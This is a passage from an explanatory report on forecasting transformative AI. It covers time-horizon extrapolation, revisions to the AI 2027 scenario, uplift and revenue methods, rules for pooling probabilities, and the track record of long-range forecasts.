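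### From a horizon to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the calculation is short:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon).

The table starts from 27 hours and compares the recent doubling time with the seven months that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
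| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | 28 months | 55 months |

With November 2026 as the starting point, the dates range from September 2027 to mid-2031. Raising the target from one work-year to three adds only six months at the faster pace, but switching to the slower pace nearly doubles every wait.

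The pace a forecaster uses depends partly on how much of the past they count. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In early 2026 a forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that the faster trend would slow in 2026 or 2027. The post argued that AI companies could not keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, once it made up a large share of their computing budgets. By November 2026 horizons were still growing tenfold a year. The slowdown may still come, but a forecaster who had assumed it for 2026 would have been too cautious.

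The forecast also depends on how much reliability is required. The table uses 50% horizons, but few companies would give a year-long project to a worker with even odds of failing. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, requiring 80% reliability adds two and a half doublings, or nine months at the faster pace and 17 at the slower one.

It is also unclear how long a task must be before further length stops mattering. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one bug, but they can divide up a month-long project. Most projects that take years may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks. An AI that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing the work of others. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a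 six-month project cleanly enough might take two months, but it could still work for a surprisingly large class of software. At the current pace, AI would reach a 50% horizon of 80 hours in less than six months, though completing such tasks consistently requires a higher success rate and would come later.

### AI 2027 and a curve that reaches infinity

The AI Futures Project has built its forecasts around this trend. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described how AI might go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In a note added in November 2025, the writers explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates.

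One of the models behind the scenario extrapolated time horizons and put substantial weight on growth that was faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, then n doublings take

d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

However large n is, the total never reaches 10d. With d at 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after three years.

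The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). On such a curve, AI's present ability has surprisingly little effect on the date. For example, a 27-hour horizon would grow to 2,000 hours in about 17 months. A 27-second horizon, 3,600 times shorter, would take only 13 months longer if its first doubling also took 3.6 months. With ordinary exponential growth, the difference would be 42 months. titotal argued that the forecast depended mostly on the shape of the curve, and that there was little evidence for that shape, since many curves fit the few available measurements.

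The usual defence is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, but going from one minute to two may require a new ability. Cotra's point about dividing up long projects supports this. If an AI could do tasks of every length better than people, it would have no finite horizon, so the curve would have to bend upwards before then.

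Forecasters must still choose which curve to fit to the measurements. METR compared several curves for 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Doubling times have since fallen to about 110 days. The growth rate may be rising continuously, or it may have risen once, from a slower exponential to a faster one.

GPT-5 was an early test of the AI 2027 curve. A commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, read the curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025 and called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against it. By the spring of 2026, the best model had reached just over three hours. The curve was therefore too steep, but its prediction was only months early.

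Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reached a similar verdict on the other numerical predictions in their scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated in February that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events they had described for 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

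### Which revisions came from new data?

In December 2025 the group published the AI Futures Model. It uses time horizons to estimate how much effective computing the Automated Coder will require. It then simulates how soon companies will get there, including the help that AI gives to AI research. The medians have moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
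| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues made two changes with large effects. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required from three work-years to one.

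The formula shows roughly how much each change contributed. The best 80% horizon in April was about an hour and a half. At 5.5 months per doubling, reaching 6,000 hours would take 66 months. A doubling time of 4 months reduces that to 48, and the lower target then reduces it to 41 or 42. About three quarters of the reduction therefore comes from the faster trend and a quarter from the change of target. The full model gives earlier dates than this because it lets AI speed up its own development. Lifland's median moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's, and the published reasons don't include a lower target, which also suggests that the change of target was the smaller factor.

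But new data explains only part of the faster trend. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave three reasons for the faster trend: METR's revised tasks, new models that stayed on it, and further analysis of measurements they already had. The retest of GPT-4 and GPT-5 showed that the revised tasks made the trend steeper without any new model. Only the new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were evidence that AI itself was still improving at that speed.

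The August revision changed the method more than the dates. Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as only slightly shorter and said the evidence behind them had improved. They now saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. They didn't know which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagreed strongly about how far the trend would bend upwards, which could produce vastly different dates. By then the group had accepted much of what titotal's criticism implied, though it kept time horizons as one of three methods.

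### Forecasting from uplift and revenue

Their preferred alternative is the formula for coding uplift. With Kokotajlo's inputs, in which uplift rises from 2 to 20 and the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, it puts the Automated Coder 21 months away. An uplift target is easier to interpret than a time horizon. A company whose programmers work 20 times as fast with AI would plausibly give up the programmers before the AI, but nobody can say with any confidence that the same is true at a 2,000-hour horizon. The group's full model puts the required uplift at 32 in the median case, which would take 25 months, so even this target leaves the date uncertain by a few months.

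The doubling time has weaker support. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because one of the models behind the rise, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of five, the Automated Coder would arrive in 15 months instead of 21.

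All these figures start from what employees believe about their own speed, and in METR's trial of early-2025 tools, programmers thought the tools made them faster when they actually made them slower. The group replies that a steady bias doesn't affect the doubling time. If employees always reported three times their real extra speed, the real values would be a third of 0.25 and a third of 3, which is still a twelvefold increase. This argument works for the trend but not for the starting level, since a reported uplift of 4 would mean a real uplift of 2. It also fails if the bias grows, for example because excitement about a new model makes people overrate it more than the last one.

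The third method uses AI companies' revenue, a figure taken from their accounts rather than their employees' impressions. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of $2.5 billion within nine months of release.

A forecaster still has to decide how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Setting that figure ten times too high delays the forecast date by one year if revenue keeps growing tenfold a year, and by about two years if growth slows to threefold. Revenue also depends on prices and on how readily businesses adopt AI, so it partly measures deployment.

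Lifland and colleagues were surprised that methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave quite similar dates for the Automated Coder, and found this somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the methods differ only in how they estimate one input, the effective compute that the Automated Coder requires. All three use the same assumptions about how quickly companies will acquire that compute and how much AI will speed up research in the meantime.

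### METR's study of Anthropic

Three months later the group had better evidence about how much AI was speeding up research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They also held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

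The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

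METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the total is 1.9, AI's part comes to

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7,

which matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues took from the study, and to which even their most aggressive August distribution had given less than a 4% chance. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3, which would have been much less surprising. So the size of the model's error depends on which set of companies gives the better reading, as well as on a guess about causes.

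Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April could explain the scores of public models alone. Only the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to avoid concluding that progress has kept accelerating.

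The study nevertheless had a large effect on the forecasts. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, but by November the whole group expected one in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They had used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
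| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift | mid 2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has taken over | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

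The earliest date is the least trustworthy. A speed-up of this size was very unlikely under the model, so the simulations that pass the filter are its most extreme ones, and they may match the new figure for reasons unrelated to what happened at Anthropic. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth. The group tried to find out what had gone wrong with its model but reached no firm conclusion.

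Part of the November revision was also a late response to older evidence. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks before METR's study, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Well-informed people had expected much less, including Greenblatt, who had forecast between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who dramatically changed their forecast because of METR's study should have done so months earlier.

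Even with inside access, it can be hard to decide whether a company has reached a milestone. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

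### Can coding stand in for other work?

Nearly all these measurements concern programming and AI research, while transformative AI would have to affect the whole economy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing METR's chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects that reading. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents also did substantially worse when reviewers judged their work as a whole than when it was scored by automatic tests.

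Coding may be the most favourable case. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted both fields, and a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. On a fourth measure, where models had no outside tools, Epoch found no clear acceleration, though it had too little early data to rule it out.

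METR replies that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, from different starting levels. If so, a field in which AI's horizon is 100 times shorter than in coding is 6.6 doublings behind, a delay of two years if horizons double every 3.6 months and almost four if they double every seven. But AI may improve more slowly in fields without checkable answers, and then the delay would keep growing.

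The AI Futures Project instead argues that coding and research matter because they produce better AI. Once AI can do a company's research, the group expects it to develop the missing skills quickly. Automated researchers would still need to find out whether an AI was doing other kinds of work well, and the November tests suggest that models are weak at this. None of the evaluations that the models designed were useful to METR's staff.

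Models that lead a capability index can still fall short at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that led its capability index.

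## How are several milestones or methods combined into one forecast?

Forecasts based on growth records, computing-power models and capability trends give different dates for transformative AI. To combine them into one probability distribution, a forecaster has to decide which intermediate events to track and how to merge the different probabilities.

### Which milestones are worth watching?

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 40% chance by 2040 and is considering two possible milestones for 2028. Milestone A has a 50% chance. The forecast would rise to 60% if it happened and fall to 20% if it didn't. Milestone B has only a 5% chance. The forecast would rise to 90% if it happened, but fall only to about 37% if it didn't.

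B would cause the bigger jump, but the forecaster will probably learn very little by waiting for it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, used a measure that takes account of both the size of the change and its likelihood. It is based on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

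H is 1 when the probability p is 50%, and 0 when the answer is certain. The value of information is the present entropy minus the entropy the forecaster expects to have after learning whether the event happened:

A: 0.971 − (0.5 × 0.971 + 0.5 × 0.722) ≈ 0.125

B: 0.971 − (0.05 × 0.469 + 0.95 × 0.953) ≈ 0.042

Event A would remove about 13% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average, and event B about 4%.

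To find good milestones, the team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2070, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their forecast of the target. For each event, they could assume that the earlier ones had happened, which produces a "conditional tree". The team then wrote 75 questions with resolution criteria, sometimes using rather distant stand-ins for the events. For example, one expert proposed the arrival of AI that plans and understands its strategic situation. The resulting question was whether Joe Carlsmith, the researcher whose definition the expert had used, would say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident such a system exists.

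The target was human extinction through AI by 2100, so only the method applies to timelines, not the scores. Eight superforecasters rated a selection of the questions. Those resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms, but they still removed little uncertainty. The most informative question, with a score of 6.3%, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective global response. A popular question about human-machine intelligence parity by 2040 scored 0.14%.

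With so few people, one person's answers can determine a ranking. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be keeping many people from voting, moving freely or using their money. Its score averaged 3.6%, but one superforecaster's answers gave it 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. A separate group of 11 experts found the questions for 2050 to 2070 more informative than those for 2030 (5.9% against 0.6%), which limits the questions' use as early warnings.

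The scores also depend on people knowing how they would react. Two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between the main survey and a follow-up less than a year later. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the two were responding to the news or to the exercise of thinking through scenarios.

### Four answers from the same two numbers

Now suppose that one source gives transformative AI a 60% chance by some date and another gives 5%. The simplest way to pool them is to average the probabilities, which gives 32.5%. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are 60/40 = 1.5 and 5/95 ≈ 0.053, so

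pooled odds = √(1.5 × 0.053) ≈ 0.28, and pooled probability = 0.28 / 1.28 ≈ 22%.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each of several pooling rules gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct if the numbers come from alternative cases, only one of which applies. For example, if two models are equally credible and exactly one is right, the correct probability is their average, 32.5%.

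If the sources instead have independent evidence about the same case, the forecaster should multiply their odds and divide by the odds of their shared prior. With a prior of 50%, the combined forecast is about 7%. With a prior of 10%, it is about 42%, because the first forecast then reflects strong evidence in favour and the second only weak evidence against. The same two forecasts can therefore justify anything from 7% to 42%, depending on the prior and on whether the evidence behind them is independent.

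The geometric mean is exactly right in narrower conditions, for example when both sources hold independent evidence, start from 50% and overstate the strength of their evidence by a factor of two on the log-odds scale. Its usual defence is more general. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls it the most natural rule with a property named external Bayesianity, which means that when everyone agrees on the strength of new evidence, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after. Suppose new evidence doubles the odds. The 60% becomes 75% and the 5% becomes 9.5%, and their geometric pool is 36%. Doubling the odds of the old 22% pool also gives 36%. With plain averaging, updating first gives 42% and updating afterwards gives 49%.

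Someone who prefers averaging can rightly reply that it is a mistake to keep the old weights. If exactly one model is right, the new evidence also counts in favour of the model that made it more likely. The weight on the 60% model should therefore rise from 50% to about 60%, and the average is then 49% by either route.

The rules also treat extreme forecasts differently. If the second source says 0.1% instead of 5%, the average only falls to 30%, while the geometric pool drops from 22% to under 4%. The larger drop is desirable if the source has an excellent reason for its confidence, and harmful if it is careless. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives as one reason to average that no single unreliable source can move the result very far. A reader replied with the example of a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in a hundred million and the tenth says one in ten,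 the average is about one in a hundred, which would make a ticket look like a bargain.

Another objection in *Average probabilities, not log odds* is that the geometric rule can break the laws of probability. For example, three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric rule gives every outcome 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5% rather than 100%. In a timeline, pooling the chance of arrival in each decade can therefore give a different forecast from pooling the chance of arrival by the end of each decade.

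Averaging can understate the combined evidence when forecasters know different things. If two people start from 50% and each reach 80% on independent evidence, together they should reach 94%, but their average is still 80%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of differing forecasts does not match any possible body of evidence, even if each forecast does. They recommend "extremizing", which means moving the average further from the starting point. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which a version of this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Those scores came from questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about how to pool dates for transformative AI.

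### Epoch's ten forecasts

In 2023 Epoch AI used both rules in a review of ten influential timelines. Eight of its staff weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be essentially accurate, and each judgement-based forecast by how likely they thought the forecaster was to be well calibrated.

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | |
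| Cotra's biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.28 |
| Growth modes, building on Hanson's work | 8% | 0.16 |
| Count of the insights AI still needs | 8% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 0.03 |
| **Judgements** | | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 60% | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 60% | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 0.12 |
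| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 40% | 0.08 |

Epoch AI averaged the probabilities from the model-based forecasts, because each model starts from different assumptions, and got a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050, with a median arrival year of 2089. For the judgement-based forecasts, where each forecaster had already considered many kinds of evidence, it used the geometric mean of the odds and got a 57% chance by 2050, with a median of 2045. Both results are less precise than they appear, because the forecasts did not all define transformative AI in the same way.

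The reviewers' weights for the models differed widely. One put 0.83 on Cotra's model, and another put only 0.14 on it and 0.43 on Davidson's. A sensitivity analysis, which changes one choice at a time, shows how much this matters. The table below pools the models' published chances by 2050. (The first figure is 29%, not Epoch's 27%, because Epoch pooled smooth curves that it had fitted to each forecast.)

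| Weights on the models | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight reviewers | 29% | 24% |
| Reviewer who most favoured Cotra's model | 41% | 39% |
| Reviewer who least favoured it | 16% | 13% |

Changing the pooling rule moves the result by two to five percentage points, while changing the reviewer moves it by about 25. Replacing Cotra's 47% with the 20% that her model yields with superforecasters' inputs lowers the combined forecast from 29% to 15%. Epoch AI, however, found the totals more sensitive to the pooling rule than to the weights. That may be true for very distant dates, when one model gives a probability near 100% that transformative AI has arrived and another gives a much lower one. For example, 99.9% and 30% average 65%, but their geometric pool is 95%.

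For the judgements, neither choice makes much difference. A plain average also gives 57%, and using each of the eight reviewers' weights separately gives averages from 54% to 59%.

The five models are probably not alternatives of which only one is right. Davidson deliberately left out any estimate of how much computing power AGI needs, so his 11% and Cotra's 47% could both be reasonable conclusions from different information. Brain emulation is a separate route to the same target. If machine learning has a 47% chance of getting there by 2050 and emulation has 25%, the chance that at least one does is 60% if they are independent, and 47% if emulation succeeds only when machine learning does. Averaging the two gives 36%, which is lower than the chance for machine learning alone, even though adding a second route cannot make success less likely.

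### When agreement adds little

The five judgement-based forecasts in Epoch's review are close together, but they are not all independent. Cotra's personal forecast uses an updated version of her own model, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review, so treating all of these as separate evidence counts Cotra's model several times. Convergence Analysis also warns about information cascades, in which people adopt a view partly because others hold it, and others then take the growing agreement as further evidence.

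Counting the same evidence twice can change a combined forecast a lot. Suppose the prior is 10% and three forecasters each report 30%. If they hold independent evidence, the combined probability is 86%. If all three have read the same report and nothing else, it is still 30%.

Shared assumptions cause a similar problem. Suppose ten arguments for AGI by some date all depend on computing power continuing to grow, which has a 60% chance, and each also depends on a separate condition with a 50% chance. Each argument then has a 30% chance of being sound. Treating them as independent gives a 97% chance that at least one is sound. But all ten fail if computing power stops growing, so the true figure is just under 60%, and adding more such arguments can't raise it above 60%.

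Tammet and colleagues show that the final probabilities of several arguments don't contain enough information to work out how much the arguments overlap. Their remedy is to record which uncertain premises each argument uses. For timelines, that means listing the data, assumptions and authors behind each method before counting how many methods agree. The AI Futures Project's three methods, for example, use the same assumptions about the growth of computing power.

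### The case for broad timelines

Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* argues that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a wide distribution, rather than choosing between "short" and "long" timelines. Anyone confident in a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that equally informed people who disagree see things more clearly. Those people also come from different fields, and no one is well placed to judge all their evidence.

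Many of the experts themselves have broad distributions. When the essay appeared, Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. The essay's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. It suggests that a reader could reasonably mix the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch, gave in 2023 for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

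A distribution this wide still affects decisions. Forethought gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, which is high enough to justify preparing now. But a project that takes five years to produce results still keeps about 80% of its expected value.

The main objection to averaging forecasts is that it can hide a well-supported view. If one forecaster gives a 90% chance by 2030 and another gives 10%, an equal mixture gives 50%, the same result as if neither had any idea. If the first forecaster has seen measurements that the second hasn't, the mixture loses much of that evidence. Disagreement can also last because forecasters are predicting different events or ignoring new results, and neither is a reason for anyone else to be less certain.

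The weights in a mixture of forecasts can change as evidence arrives. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI by 2040 a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, so weighting them equally yields 50%. If something then happens that the first had given a 40% chance and the second 4%, the weights should become ten to one in favor of the first. The mixture rises to about 83%, even if neither forecaster changes their mind about 2040. This works only if both stated their probabilities for the event beforehand, so forecasters who disagree about 2040 should also publish forecasts for the next year or two, on questions where they expect different answers.

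## How have long-range and AI forecasts turned out?

Past success is a reason to trust forecasters only if some of their forecasts have come due and someone has scored them. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for such records because the organisation makes predictions ten or more years ahead when it decides on grants. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from these records.

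### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by then is much harder. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it could only do well on IQ tests, or only beat people at chess. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet first fit that description depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

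The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50% sure but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%, and most old reports use words like "possibly" or don't state their confidence. Most also lack a baseline, such as the guesses of educated non-experts or a simple extension of the trend. Without one, a forecaster can look skilled by making only easy predictions.

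Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies had gone back to check the forecasts.

### Half a century of published forecasts

Open Philanthropy commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) to avoid some of these problems. The research team collected 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. The team could establish what had happened for 435 of them. It generally counted a forecast as correct if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so an event predicted in ten years could come up to three years early or late. By that rule, 35% were correct.

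| Method | Forecasts checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

(The other 15 forecasts used rarer methods.)

The success rate of forecasts barely varied with how far ahead they looked. Forecasts for exactly ten years ahead were correct 34% of the time, and those for more than 20 years ahead 36%. But under the 30% rule, distant forecasts have a wider window in which to count as correct, with six years for a ten-year forecast and 18 years for a thirty-year forecast.

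Mullins compared these results with a random guesser, who would have been right 21% of the time, and concluded that every method beats guessing, but the analysis doesn't show this for expert opinion. Mullins tested whether any method did significantly worse than the guesser and found none, which is weaker than showing that they did better. The experts' success rate was 17% after outliers were removed. The trend forecasts, at nearly 50%, were well above the benchmark, but Muehlhauser finds the benchmark unconvincing. It assumes a guesser who picks years at random, and some of the forecasts were much easier to get right than that, such as the forecast that most of the world's people would still be Asian in 2000.

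Experts may also have done worse than trends because their questions were harder, which makes the gap between the two less informative. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, which asked about inventions such as general immunisation against bacteria and viruses. Half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on the growth of cities and rural populations.

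Albright (2002) found a similar difference between fields in forecasts from 1967. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to the fact that computing was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. This is encouraging for models that rely on computing power. But lasting trends are easier to identify in hindsight, and the world population curve of 1960 also followed the data closely for decades before it failed.

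### Twenty-five years of nuclear weapons and borders

The best test of long-range probabilities comes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last 25-year questions came due in 2022.

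Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years, they estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. In 1997, they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. They spent about a minute on each country.

The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't:

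score = (probability − outcome)².

A forecaster who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which change occurred within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists wrong when they gave more than 50% | 23% | 24% |
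| Generalists wrong when they gave more than 50% | 45% | 27% |

The specialists clearly did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons. They also beat a formula that gave every country the average rate of change, which could be known only in hindsight. On borders, the specialists did no better than the generalists, and both groups' accuracy declined two and a half times as fast as it did on nuclear weapons when they forecast further ahead.

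A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports how well the forecasters distinguished countries that went nuclear from those that did not. Given one random country of each kind, the specialists' 25-year forecasts rank the pair correctly about 97% of the time, and the generalists' 89%. The paper attributes these high figures partly to easy questions and partly to unusually good forecasters.

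This is evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead, but only three countries account for all the changes in nuclear status. India had exploded a device in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea already had weapons programmes when the forecasts were made. The forecasters also had to rank many countries by risk, whereas someone forecasting transformative AI has to date one event, with no list of candidates to rank. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

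They also rescored the forecasts, in case readers disputed what had happened or thought history could easily have gone another way. Counting Iran as a nuclear power slightly increased the specialists' advantage. Counting the border between China and India as changed made both groups' 25-year scores worse by about the same amount, from 0.15 to 0.17.

In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and other forecasters put it at 13%. No such use occurred, so the specialists scored better. If it had, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better. People who dismiss a rare event look like the best forecasters until it happens, so a good record in calm years is a poor reason to trust someone's low estimate of a sudden transformation.

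### Early predictions of human-level AI

AI predictions have a worse reputation than geopolitical ones. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions made since 1950 about when machines would match human thinking. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

The experts often disagreed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction, as did 13 of 33 predictions by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the 1990s, followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had added nothing to the predictions.

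They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but found little support for it. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of their expected death.

The experts' habit of saying "in about twenty years" is a good reason to doubt that they worked out their dates carefully. But it can't show that all the dates are wrong, because a group that always says "twenty years" will eventually be right, even if it knows nothing about when AGI will arrive. Predictions made in the 1960s with that interval failed long ago, but the usual prediction in 2012 gave a year between 2028 and 2037, which is where many forecasters with far more evidence now put AGI.

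Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later studied five famous statements about AI, including the Dartmouth workshop proposal and a book by Kurzweil. They again found that experts were overconfident, and they judged models to be better than expert opinion.

### Mathematics came decades early

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem.

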